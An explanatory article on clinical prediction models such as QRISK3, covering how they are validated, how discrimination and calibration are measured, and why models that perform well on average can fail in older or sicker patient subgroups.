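# When clinical prediction models fail in patient subgroups: detection, reporting, retraining and revision

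## What is a clinical prediction model, and what does validating it on a whole population show?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of a disease or outcome from characteristics such as age, blood pressure and existing illnesses. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a future event within a stated time, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors use these estimates to decide who needs a further test, closer monitoring or a drug. Researchers have produced more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease alone, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024), but very few models in any field reach routine practice.

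QRISK3 is a clinical prediction model that estimates the chance that a person with no history of cardiovascular disease will develop it within ten years. It counts coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke (a stroke from a blocked artery) and transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") as cardiovascular disease. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, built it from the records of general practices in England. Its predictors, the patient characteristics it uses, include age, ethnic origin, the deprivation of the patient's home area, smoking, body mass index, blood pressure, cholesterol and family history. They also include diagnoses such as diabetes and migraine, and medicines such as steroid tablets. Women and men have separate equations.

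The score matters because doctors use it to decide on treatment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues clinical guidance for England. Its *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) recommends using QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease, and offering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to anyone whose ten-year risk is 10% or more. Small differences in the equation can therefore change the advice a patient receives. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues give the example of a 44-year-old man who smokes heavily and has migraine. His estimated risk was 9.2% with the previous version's set of predictors and 11% with the newer equations, which include migraine.

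### From characteristics to a risk

The commonest form for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. The model first adds up a weighted sum of the predictors, the linear predictor (LP), and then converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1:

LP = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = exp(LP) / (1 + exp(LP))

Here x₁ to xₖ are the patient's predictor values and b₁ to bₖ are their weights. The intercept, b₀, sets the risk of a patient whose predictors all equal zero. LP is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, so adding 0.69 to it doubles the odds.

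*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete model of this kind for death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its intercept is −4.365. A previous heart attack adds 0.685 to the LP, low blood pressure adds 1.386, and age adds 0.0073 × ((age/10)³ − 221.1). A man of 60 with an average electrocardiogram reading and none of the model's other risk factors has an LP of about −4.40 and a risk of 1.2%. A previous heart attack and low blood pressure would together raise his risk to 8.9%. Being 80 instead of 60, without either finding, would raise it by about as much, to 9.6%.

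QRISK3 uses a related form, the Cox model, which can learn from patients whose records stop early. It needs to: half of the patients in the training data had less than 4.4 years of follow-up. The weighted sum stays, without an intercept, and the conversion becomes

risk by time t = 1 − S₀(t)^exp(LP)

where S₀(t) is the probability that a patient with all predictors at their baseline values is still free of the disease at time t. Machine learning methods replace the weighted sum with something more elaborate, but what comes out is still a risk, and researchers check it in the same way.

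### Training and validation

Training a model means choosing the intercept and weights that best fit patients whose outcomes are already known. The weights can also fit chance patterns in those patients, which is called overfitting and makes the model perform worse on new patients. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They trained models to predict death from four real predictors and ten columns of random noise, 500 times at each of several sample sizes. A model trained on all the patients had a C-statistic of 0.815, where 0.5 means ranking patients no better than chance and 1 means ranking them perfectly. Models trained on small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1 on their own training data.

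Internal validation estimates how much of a model's apparent performance will remain in new patients from the same population. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into k equal groups, usually five or ten. They train the model on all groups but one, test it on the group left out, repeat until each group has been left out once, and average the results.

The bootstrap takes a different route to the same estimate:

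1. Train the model on all the data and record its apparent performance.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from the data with replacement, so that some patients appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Train a new model on that sample, repeating every modelling step, and measure it both on the sample and on the original data. The gap between the two is the optimism.
4. Repeat some 500 times, average the optimism and subtract it from the apparent performance.

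If the apparent C-statistic is 0.84 and the average optimism is 0.03, the corrected C-statistic is 0.81. Either method lets the final model use every patient, unlike setting aside a random portion as held-out data. Collins and colleagues advise against holding out data in small datasets because it leaves too few patients to train the model and too few to test it.

External validation applies the finished model, with its weights unchanged, to different patients, who may come from another hospital, another country or a later period. In practice, the term is used loosely. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues randomly allocated 981 practices (7.89 million patients) to training and 328 others (2.67 million) to testing. No practice was in both groups, but all contributed data to the same database and used the same computer system, and the developers called for an independent study as a more stringent test.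 Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) provided one in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, scoring nearly a million patients from a separate UK database.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The C-statistic, also known as the AUC, measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it.

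Suppose two patients had heart attacks, with predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three did not, with predicted risks of 20%, 8% and 5%. Pairing each patient who had a heart attack with each who did not gives six pairs. The patient at 30% had a higher predicted risk than all three patients without heart attacks, and the patient at 12% had a higher predicted risk than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the C-statistic is 5/6, or 0.83.

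In its developers' test, QRISK3 scored 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men. (When follow-up is incomplete, researchers use a variant called Harrell's C, which is interpreted the same way.) Livingstone and colleagues found 0.863 and 0.832. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, which introduced a proposed successor called QR4, reported 0.831 and 0.812 for QRISK3 on external validation. The declines are modest and all of these values are high, but there is no universal threshold for a good score. Riley and colleagues note that 0.6 may count as high when the outcome is hard to predict.

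### Calibration

If every predicted risk in the five-patient example were halved, the C-statistic would still be 0.83, because the order of the risks would not change. But the patient at 12% would now be at 6% and would no longer be offered a statin. This kind of error can be detected by checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

The simplest measure is the E/O ratio, expected events divided by observed events. If the predicted risks of 1,000 patients add up to 80 events and 100 occur, the ratio is 0.8 and the model predicts too little risk. A ratio above 1 means it predicts too much. In the developers' test of QRISK3, the mean predicted risk in women was 4.7% against an observed 5.8%, a ratio of about 0.81. In men it was 6.4% against 7.5%, or 0.85. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues still judged the equations well calibrated, because predicted and observed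 risks were close across tenths of patients ranked by predicted risk. That judgement seems generous, given that the predicted risk in women was nearly a fifth too low.

An E/O ratio of 1 can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, suppose a model predicts a risk of 2% for each of 500 patients and 40% for each of 100 others. The expected number of events is 10 in the larger group and 40 in the smaller. If 25 events occur in each group, the expected and observed totals are both 50, so the ratio is 1. But the model has underestimated the risk in the larger group, where 5% of patients had the event, and overestimated it in the smaller group, where 25% did.

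The calibration slope detects this. Researchers fit a new logistic regression to the test data with the model's LP as the only predictor, and the slope is LP's coefficient. In the example, the two predicted risks are 3.49 apart on the log-odds scale and the two observed frequencies are 1.85 apart, so the slope is 1.85/3.49, or 0.53. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme (too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones), which is the usual sign of overfitting. If the slope is above 1, the predictions are too close together.

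A model can have a good E/O ratio and a poor calibration slope, or the reverse. When Riley and colleagues tested the heart attack model on 38,642 new patients, expected and observed deaths agreed to within about 1%, but the slope was 0.72. Their second example, a model that predicts the return of breast cancer, had a slope of 1.10, not clearly different from 1, but an E/O ratio of about 0.79. Riley and colleagues therefore want both numbers reported beside a calibration plot, a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. Splitting patients into ten groups by predicted risk is a poor substitute for the curve, because nine of the ten groups in the heart attack data had average predictions below 20%, and the worst errors were above that.

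### Thresholds

Clinicians use a risk threshold to decide which patients to offer treatment. NICE's threshold, for example, is 10%, and 17.2% of patients in the developers' test had a predicted risk at or above it. Two further measures, sensitivity and specificity, depend on the threshold chosen. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whose predicted risk is below it.

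Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients will develop the disease, and the model gives 170 patients, including 45 of those 60, a risk of 10% or more. At a 10% threshold, sensitivity is 45/60, or 75%. Of the 940 patients who stay well, 815 fall below the threshold, so specificity is 87%. If the threshold is raised to 20% with the same model, 80 patients are at or above it, 28 of whom will develop the disease, so sensitivity falls to 47% and specificity rises to 94%.

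Because of this dependence, Riley and colleagues prefer net benefit, which weighs the two kinds of error against each other. To calculate it, the number of unnecessary treatments is multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, and subtracted from the number of future cases treated. The result is then divided by the number of patients. At a threshold of 10% the weight is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out treating one future case. In the invented example, the model's net benefit is 45 − 125/9, or about 31, per 1,000 patients, compared with −44 for treating everybody. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also includes a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit in its core set, along with the C-statistic, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the outcome.

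### What a good overall result leaves untested

A model that does well on all of these measures has shown average accuracy for one mix of patients, in one place and period. This rules out gross overfitting. A health service using the model on similar people can expect it to predict roughly the right number of events and, overall, to rank patients sensibly by risk.

A model that performs well in one population may perform worse in another. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an external test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median C-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the new data. About a third of the fall came from case mix, because the new patients resembled one another more and so were harder for any model to rank by risk. A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time.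 EuroSCORE, a model for deaths in hospital after heart surgery, kept a C-statistic between 0.79 and 0.85 in British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, but by the end of that period its average predicted risk was 7.6%, while actual mortality was 2.8%.

The average also reveals little about a small group inside the tested population. In Livingstone and colleagues' validation data, about 1% of women had a score of 3 or more on the Charlson index, which summarises how many serious chronic illnesses a patient has. If such a group supplied 3% of all events and the model predicted twice its actual risk, the overall E/O ratio would move only from 1.00 to 1.03, which would probably go unnoticed. Overall results can hide poor performance in large groups too. In the same study, QRISK3's C-statistic was 0.863 for all women but 0.613 for those aged 75 to 84.

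Researchers who find such a failure can report it, so that doctors know which patients the predictions are unreliable for. They can also train a separate model on the subgroup alone, or revise the full model by recalibrating its risks for the subgroup or changing its predictors and weights. Each response relies on data from far fewer patients than the original model had, so the overfitting that training and validation were meant to control becomes a problem again.

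## How much worse do these models perform in older or sicker patients?

QRISK3's C-statistic falls steadily with age in women. Livingstone and colleagues (2022) tested the model using UK general practice records from 2004 to 2016, covering 494,865 women and 473,392 men aged 25 to 84 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin treatment at the start. Among women, the C-statistic was 0.765 at ages 25 to 44, 0.708 at 45 to 64, 0.641 at 65 to 74 and 0.613 at 75 to 84. For all women together it was 0.863. The 95% confidence interval for the oldest group is 0.604 to 0.622, so chance does not explain the gap.

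Even the youngest age band scores well below the overall figure, because many pairs in the whole population compare a woman in her seventies with one in her thirties, and age alone usually ranks them correctly. Pairs within a single band are closer in age, so they are harder to rank.

### QRISK3 in people with chronic illnesses

The decline with illness is smaller. Women with a Charlson index of 0 had a C-statistic of 0.861. It was 0.843 at an index of 1, 0.789 at 2 and 0.754 at 3 or more. The sickest group contained only 5,189 women, so its confidence interval is wider, from 0.726 to 0.782. (Livingstone and colleagues left cardiovascular disease out of the index, since nobody in the cohort had it.)

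Men's C-statistics were lower than women's in every group, and they fell in much the same way:

| Men | C-statistic of QRISK3 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.832 | 0.827–0.836 |
| Aged 25–44 | 0.740 | 0.727–0.753 |
| Aged 45–64 | 0.679 | 0.672–0.686 |
| Aged 65–74 | 0.606 | 0.596–0.615 |
| Aged 75–84 | 0.590 | 0.580–0.601 |
| Charlson index 0 | 0.824 | 0.818–0.829 |
| Charlson index 1 | 0.830 | 0.819–0.840 |
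| Charlson index 2 | 0.728 | 0.709–0.747 |
| Charlson index 3 or more | 0.695 | 0.665–0.724 |

A single chronic illness made no visible difference in men. The fall came at an index of 2.

Serious chronic illnesses accumulate with age, so the groups with higher Charlson scores are also older. Livingstone and colleagues reported results by age and by Charlson score separately, so we can't tell how much of the fall in C-statistic from 0.861 to 0.754 would remain among women of the same age. The Charlson groups still mix younger and older people, which is probably why even the sickest women had a higher C-statistic than women aged 75 to 84.

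Missing data may have lowered all of these numbers a little. Only about 15% of patients had a cholesterol ratio on record before follow-up began, and the researchers estimated the rest from the other variables. But this would affect every age band, and other studies found similarly weak ranking in old age. Livingstone and colleagues cite C-statistics of 0.63 in an American cohort and 0.67 in a European one for whole-population cardiovascular models applied to people over 65.

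Age is the strongest predictor of cardiovascular disease, so at current thresholds nearly all older people qualify for a statin, whatever their other characteristics. Ranking 80-year-olds by risk more accurately would therefore change few offers of treatment. It would still help a doctor and patient decide whether another daily tablet is worth taking, but QRISK3 adds little to what they can judge from the patient's age.

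### Risks that are too high or too low

QRISK3 also overestimated risk in older people and in those with several illnesses, with the largest error among patients with high predicted risks. In younger women, its predictions were slightly too low. Livingstone and colleagues calculated the observed risks with a method that accounts for competing risks, such as dying of cancer before having a heart attack. QRISK3 does not account for competing risks, and deaths from other causes are most common in the groups where it overestimated. The same researchers built a model called CRISK to correct for this omission.

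The Framingham risk score, an older American model, made the opposite error in older patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the score on 1.1 million British women aged 35 to 74. Overall, it predicted about 3% more events over ten years than occurred (an E/O ratio of 1.03). But when analysed in five-year age bands, the score overestimated risk from ages 40 to 64 and underestimated it from 70 to 74, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the total.

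Because of these errors, a doctor relying on the Framingham score would have treated some middle-aged women unnecessarily and missed some women in their early seventies who needed treatment. The usual calibration plot, which groups women by predicted risk, showed only slight overestimation among women at higher risk.

QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, did better on the same women, although its overall E/O ratio of 1.01 was almost the same as Framingham's. Its predictions were close to the observed risks in every age band.

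A 2014 British study by van Staa and colleagues was less favourable to QRISK2. According to Livingstone and colleagues, it found that the model overestimated ten-year risk by 2.2% in people over 65. The results may differ because the 1.1 million women were all under 75, and because van Staa and colleagues compared QRISK2 with a model that allows for competing risks, which matters most in the very old.

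QRISK2 was well calibrated across age bands, but how well it ranked patients by risk varied between general practices. Riley and colleagues calculated its C-statistic separately in 364 practices. The average was 0.83, but they estimated that the true value in a new practice could lie between 0.76 and 0.88. It tended to be lower in practices where patients were older on average or more of them smoked. These practice-level results do not show how well the model ranks older patients within each practice, but they are consistent with the decline in ranking among older patients that Livingstone and colleagues later measured directly.

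### Patients in hospital

Restricting a study to older people removes much of the variation in age, but the sickest patients can still be harder to rank by risk. *Blending Knowledge in Deep Recurrent Networks for Adverse Event Prediction* (Chakraborty, Codella and colleagues, 2021) used 2011 insurance claims for 220,093 Americans, nearly all aged 65 or over, who had left hospital after a short stay. Its models estimated the risk of unplanned readmission or unexpected death within 30 days. The models combined a neural network, which processed each patient's history of diagnoses and procedures, with measures that clinicians already considered important, such as length of stay and the Charlson index.

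The model's AUC for predicting death was 0.80 in patients held out of training. Among these patients, it fell from 0.82 in those with a Charlson index of 0 to 2 to 0.74 at 3 to 5 and 0.69 at 6 or more. The index was among the model's most influential inputs, so the fall was not due to the model lacking a measure of how ill these patients were.

The AUC varied about as much with the procedures patients had undergone. It was 0.86 after one group of minor cardiovascular procedures, 0.71 after a knee replacement and 0.69 after mechanical ventilation. Unlike patients on a ventilator, most people who have a knee replacement are not gravely ill, so severe illness cannot be the only thing that makes patients in a group hard to rank. Chakraborty and colleagues advise doctors to use the model with caution in groups where it did poorly.

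Their figures probably exaggerate the typical drop somewhat. They examined age, sex, race, procedures and the Charlson index, among other characteristics, but published only the three analyses they found most interesting, and large differences are more likely to seem interesting than small ones. Some groups were also small. For example, the AUC of 0.70 for end-stage kidney disease came from 980 patients, of whom only 3.2% (about 31) died.

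In *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock*, Hu, Lui and colleagues (2023) found a comparable decline in performance with age among intensive care patients. In cardiogenic shock, the heart fails to pump enough blood to the organs, and 30% to 50% of patients die. Their model, CShock, updates a patient's risk every hour from measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. They trained and tested it on 1,500 patients with a heart attack or worsening heart failure, 204 of whom developed cardiogenic shock.

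CShock's AUC was 0.820 overall but fell with age, from 0.855 in patients under 59 to 0.801 at ages 59 to 69, 0.775 at 70 to 79 and 0.745 at 80 or over. The four groups had only 204 cases in total, so the differences between neighbouring groups are uncertain, but the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is larger than the margins of error Hu and colleagues give. They suggest that older patients had more illnesses recorded only in doctors' written notes, which the model could not use.

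Unlike QRISK3, CShock had a higher AUC in its youngest group than in all patients together. Age was not among its ten most influential predictors, so comparing patients of similar age removed less of the information it used. Its AUC was still 0.11 lower in the oldest patients than in the youngest.

### A treatment comparison in rheumatoid arthritis

Some prediction models estimate which treatment a patient will receive, so that researchers can compare drugs without a randomised trial. These models can fail in subgroups too. Shimoni, Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition*, give an example from rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. They wanted to compare the one-year risk of anaemia in patients taking TNF-alpha blockers, which suppress a protein involved in inflammation, with the risk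 in patients taking other drugs for the disease.

A direct comparison would be misleading because doctors do not choose drugs at random. If younger patients receive TNF-alpha blockers more often, a lower rate of anaemia might reflect their age. Shimoni and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate each patient's propensity, which is the probability of receiving a TNF-alpha blocker given their characteristics. They then weighted each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. A patient with a propensity of 0.25 who received the drug counts as four patients, and one with the same propensity who did not receive it counts as 1.33. If the propensities are right, the two weighted groups resemble each other in every recorded characteristic, much as they would in a randomised trial.

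A high AUC is no sign of success here. In a perfectly randomised trial nobody could predict who gets which drug, so the AUC would be 0.5. What matters is covariate balance, the similarity of the two groups after weighting. Researchers usually measure it with the standardised mean difference (SMD), which they calculate separately for each characteristic:

SMD = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages in the treated and untreated groups, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. Suppose the average age is 55 among treated patients and 58 among untreated patients, with a standard deviation of 12 years in both groups. The SMD is 3/12, or 0.25. If weighting brings the averages to 56.0 and 56.4, the SMD falls to about 0.03. Dividing by the standard deviation puts differences in age, blood counts and the number of earlier prescriptions on the same scale.

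By convention, a standardized mean difference (SMD) above 0.1 counts as imbalance. Shimoni and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary and point out that it assumes normally distributed characteristics. It is useful as a warning, but an SMD of 0.11 is hardly worse than one of 0.09.

Their first model, an ordinary logistic regression using data on 121,915 patients with 263 characteristics each, failed even on the whole population. Several characteristics stayed above 0.1 after weighting, and the predicted propensities did not match the proportions of patients who received the drug. Recalibrating the model helped with both problems, but many patients still had a propensity close to 1, so there were almost no similar patients on other drugs to compare them with. These patients had already been taking arthritis drugs before their recorded diagnosis and almost never switched. Shimoni and colleagues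 excluded everyone who had taken such a drug in the previous year, which left 92,496 patients. After that, every characteristic was below 0.1.

They then applied the same model, without retraining it, to two narrower groups. Balance largely held in the 25,480 patients over 65, about 28% of the total. A few characteristics had larger SMDs than before, and one was slightly above 0.1. In the 4,111 patients over 75 with a history of cardiovascular disease, about 4% of the total, several characteristics had SMDs above 0.1. Shimoni and colleagues call this a significant degradation but say many researchers would still accept the result.

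The estimated effects of the drug also changed. TNF-alpha blockers appeared to lower the risk of anaemia by 0.84% in all patients, by 1.1% in those over 65 and by 1.5% in those over 75 with cardiovascular disease. The largest estimate comes from the group with the worst balance. It may be a real difference between patients, or it may partly reflect the remaining differences between those who received the drug and those who did not. Shimoni and colleagues note that the estimates varied by less than 0.1% in cross-validation, which shows that the method gives consistent answers but not that they are unbiased.

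The loss of balance is uncertain. With 263 characteristics and only 4,111 patients, a few SMDs could exceed 0.1 by chance. But the model was trained on data that included the subgroup patients, so balance might be worse in similar new patients.

Shimoni and colleagues say the next step depends on the context. Researchers may simply report the loss of performance, retrain the model for the subgroup, or revise the model for the complete dataset. Shimoni and colleagues warn about overfitting only for retraining. In their own example, they reported the loss of balance and did not retrain or revise the model.

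### Smaller and reversed differences

More recent work confirms that performance varies between patient groups, though it is not always much worse in older or sicker patients. *One Size Fits None* (2025) reports this variation in several medical prediction tasks and argues that hospitals should check a model's performance in subgroups before using it in routine care. Two studies from 2026 show how much the results of such checks can differ.

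Selder, Witteman and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, trained a model on the records of cardiology outpatients at two Amsterdam hospitals. It estimates a patient's risk of dying or having an unplanned cardiac admission within two years, so that doctors can identify patients at low enough risk to safely come back less often. The AUC was 0.77 across 199,961 visits, but 0.72 for patients aged 70 or over, 0.72 for those with heart failure and 0.73 for those with diabetes. For patients with severe kidney disease, it was 0.74, even though they had an event after 42% of visits, compared with 17% overall.

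In all seven subgroups that Selder and colleagues list, the AUC was lower than the overall figure, but never by more than 0.05. Their Amsterdam model's margin over 0.5 was less than a fifth smaller in patients aged 70 or over than in all patients, while QRISK3's was more than two-thirds smaller in women aged 75 to 84 than in all women. Part of this difference comes from the populations. Half of the Amsterdam visits were by people aged 49 to 73, and all the patients were already seeing a cardiologist, so the overall AUC depended less on easy comparisons between young, healthy people and old, sick ones. The Amsterdam model also used more information, including blood tests for heart strain and kidney function.

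Selder and colleagues checked calibration only in the full cohort. For the subgroups they report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. It was 0.12 overall and 0.16 in patients aged 70 or over. Most of that gap reflects the higher event rate in older patients. Giving every patient the average risk of their group would yield 0.14 overall and 0.19 in the older group. The model's scores were about 15% lower than these in both cases.

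That is reassuring about the model's general accuracy, but it is weak evidence about calibration. If a well-calibrated model's predictions all rose by five percentage points, its Brier score would worsen by only 0.0025. An error of that size among older patients would matter for a tool meant to decide who can skip appointments, and a calibration plot for patients over 70 could reveal it.

The second study, *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Berdaweel, Al-Azzam and colleagues, 2026), found better ranking in older people. Its models were meant to identify metabolic syndrome without a blood test, using twelve characteristics, including age, weight, smoking and diet. A person has the syndrome if they have at least three of five conditions: abdominal obesity, high blood pressure, high blood sugar, high triglycerides and low HDL cholesterol. The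 data came from interviews and examinations of 1,674 adults at four Jordanian hospitals in 2012 and 2013, and 65% of them had the syndrome.

One of the models, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.745 overall. The AUC was 0.677 in people under 45, 0.693 at ages 45 to 59, and 0.738 at 60 or over. The confidence intervals for the youngest group (0.605 to 0.747) and the oldest (0.689 to 0.785) overlap, and Berdaweel and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. The results don't suggest that the model ranks older people less accurately, and are weak evidence that it ranks them better.

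The same model did fail in people with a body mass index of 30 or more. Its AUC was 0.592 in that group, compared with 0.747 in people with an index of 25 to 29.9, and the confidence intervals are far from overlapping. Body mass index was the model's most influential predictor. Berdaweel and colleagues suggest that it may distinguish between people less well when nearly everyone in the group has a high value, though they say their data cannot establish the cause.

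## Why can a model that is accurate on average fail in a narrower group?

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 patients, 400 of whom are over 75 and have heart disease. It predicts 80 events among these 400, but 120 occur. Among the other 9,600 it predicts 960, and 920 occur. The expected and observed totals are both 1,040, so the overall E/O ratio is 1.00. The ratio is 0.67 in the subgroup and 1.04 among the other patients, where few people would notice the error.

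Training makes this sort of cancellation likely. Fitting a logistic regression usually sets the intercept so that the total numbers of expected and observed events are equal in the training data. If the model underestimates risk in one group, it must therefore overestimate it elsewhere. The totals also match in any group that has its own yes-or-no predictor, such as all patients with heart disease, but not necessarily in a group defined by a combination of characteristics, such as patients over 75 with heart disease.

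The overall C-statistic is even less sensitive to a small group. Pairing each of the 1,040 patients who had an event with each of the 8,960 who did not gives about 9.3 million pairs, of which only 33,600 (0.4%) are within the subgroup. If the C-statistic within the subgroup fell from 0.86 to 0.5 and all other pairs were unchanged, the overall figure would drop by about 0.001.

Averages across places can mislead in the same way. Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Across 12 studies with 10,014 patients, its average E/O ratio was 1.02. But the studies differed so much that the ratio in a new population could plausibly range from 0.38 to 2.72.

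Averaging hides errors without causing them. The causes differ in what they do to discrimination and calibration, and in whether anyone can remove them.

### Bias, variance and noise

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a model's error in any group into three parts. They wanted to explain differences in accuracy between ethnic groups and between the sexes, but the same arithmetic applies to groups defined by age or illness. The split is based on a hypothetical in which the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a new sample of patients of the same size.

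- **Noise** is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available predictors. It exists because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.
- **Bias** is the error that comes from the gap between that best prediction and the average prediction of the many models.
- **Variance** is the error that comes from the scatter of the models' predictions around their own average.

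For the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, the three parts add up:

error in group a = Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ

Suppose that patients of a certain kind have a true risk of 30%. The many models give them 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The noise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the bias is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of 0.2225. (The sum is less simple for the plain error rate, because random scatter sometimes corrects a biased prediction.)

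The difference in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Chen and colleagues show that if the noise differs, no model can be equally accurate in both groups unless it uses additional information or predicts less accurately than it could. They propose a more flexible model to reduce bias, more training patients to reduce variance and new predictors to reduce noise.

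The decomposition is useful for sorting causes but less so for judging how much they matter. In the example, the average model understates the patients' risk by a third, which could easily keep them from getting a treatment, yet bias makes up less than 5% of the total error. A serious calibration failure can therefore be a small part of a group's error when most of that error is noise that no choice of model would remove.

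### Narrow case mix

A model's C-statistic can also be lower in a subgroup even when the model predicts every patient's risk correctly. If the patients in a group resemble one another, their true risks are close together, so those risks do not separate future cases from the rest very well.

For a perfectly calibrated logistic model, the spread of the patients' linear predictors (LP) determines the size of this effect. Assume LP is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s among patients without the outcome.

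1. Because the model is perfectly calibrated, patients with a given LP have odds of exp(LP). For every patient without the outcome at that value, there are exp(LP) patients with it.
2. The distribution of LP among patients with the outcome is therefore the distribution among those without it, multiplied by exp(LP) and rescaled.
3. Multiplying a normal curve by exp(LP) gives another normal curve with the same standard deviation and a mean of m + s². This follows from completing the square: −(LP − m)²/2s² + LP equals −(LP − m − s²)²/2s² plus a constant.
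4. Draw one patient at random from each group. The difference between their LPs is normal, with mean s² and standard deviation s√2. The C-statistic is the probability that this difference is above zero:

C = Φ(s²/(s√2)) = Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With the wider spread, s = 1.55, the C-statistic is 0.86, and a patient one standard deviation above another has 4.7 times the odds of the outcome. With the narrower spread, s = 0.41, the C-statistic is 0.61, and the odds are only 1.5 times as high. Every predicted risk is right in both cases, so the E/O ratio and the calibration slope are 1.

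In *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, Austin and Steyerberg (2012) derived a more general version of this formula and tested it in 1,600 simulated scenarios. It was very accurate for normally distributed predictors up to a C-statistic of 0.8 to 0.9. They also tested it on 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario. For a model of 30-day mortality with 33 predictors, the formula gave 0.855 and the actual C-statistic was 0.853. It was less accurate for age alone (0.790 against an actual 0.759), probably because age was further from a normal distribution.

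QRISK3 has the same C-statistics as the example, 0.86 in all women and 0.61 in women aged 75 to 84. Narrow case mix alone could in principle cause a fall of that size, but it may not be the only cause here, since QRISK3 also overestimates risk in older people.

Age bands narrow the case mix so much because age accounts for a large part of the risk. Pennells, Kaptoge and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Risk Prediction Models Using Individual Participant Data From Multiple Studies*, trained a model of coronary heart disease in which each year of age adds 0.068 to the linear predictor. In a population whose ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, age alone gives the linear predictor a standard deviation of 1.02 and, by the formula, a C-statistic of about 0.76. Within an evenly filled ten-year band, the standard deviation of age is only 2.9 years, so that of the linear predictor falls to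 0.20 and the C-statistic to 0.56.

Pennells and colleagues compared a model's C-statistic across 37 studies, with 165,856 participants in total, and found that it was higher where ages varied more. Riley and colleagues put the difference at about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. Before Pennells and colleagues accounted for the spread of ages, real differences between the studies made up 93% of the variation in the C-statistic, and chance made up the rest. Afterwards the figure was still 75%, so other causes must have mattered too.

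They also looked at eight studies that had matched people with heart disease to people of the same age without it. Age alone had a C-statistic of 0.50 in these studies, compared with 0.64 in the 37 cohorts. Adding smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and two cholesterol measurements raised the C-statistic to 0.61 in the matched studies and 0.71 in the cohorts. Matching also distorts the weights of the matched characteristics, so the gap does not reflect case mix alone.

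A more extreme case is QFracture, which estimates the ten-year risk of a broken hip or of any major fracture due to weak bones. *Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* (Livingstone, Morales and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 5.4 million people in the UK. Its C-statistic for hip fracture in women was 0.918 across all ages, but 0.694 at ages 65 to 74 and 0.601 at 85 to 99.

A model can rank patients poorly even when its predicted risks are roughly correct on average. Ahmed, Ambler and colleagues (2022), in *Stroke risk in older British men*, applied QRISK3 to 2,669 men aged 60 to 79. They multiplied its predicted cardiovascular risks by the share of cardiovascular events that are strokes or mini-strokes. The C-statistic was only 0.63, but the ratio of expected to observed events (E/O) was 1.03. They attribute the weak ranking partly to the men's similar ages.

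### A different baseline risk

Two groups with the same recorded characteristics can differ in risk. One group may receive better treatment, for example, or screening may have found its disease earlier. If a model has no term for this difference, its intercept is wrong for at least one of the groups, and this error is bias in the decomposition.

Suppose the true log-odds of every patient in the subgroup are LP + d, where d is the same for all of them. The model then gets everyone's odds wrong by the same factor, exp(d). The order of the patients does not change, so the C-statistic within the subgroup is as high as it would be with the right intercept. The calibration slope is also still 1, because the error in log-odds is the same at every level of predicted risk.

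The 400 patients at the start of the section had an average predicted risk of 20% and an observed risk of 30%. If they all had the same characteristics, d would be 0.54 and their true odds would be 1.71 times the predicted odds. In a group with that difference, a patient with a predicted risk of 9% would have a true risk of 14.5%, and would miss a treatment offered from a predicted risk of 10%. The model would also rank members of the subgroup below patients outside it who are at lower risk.

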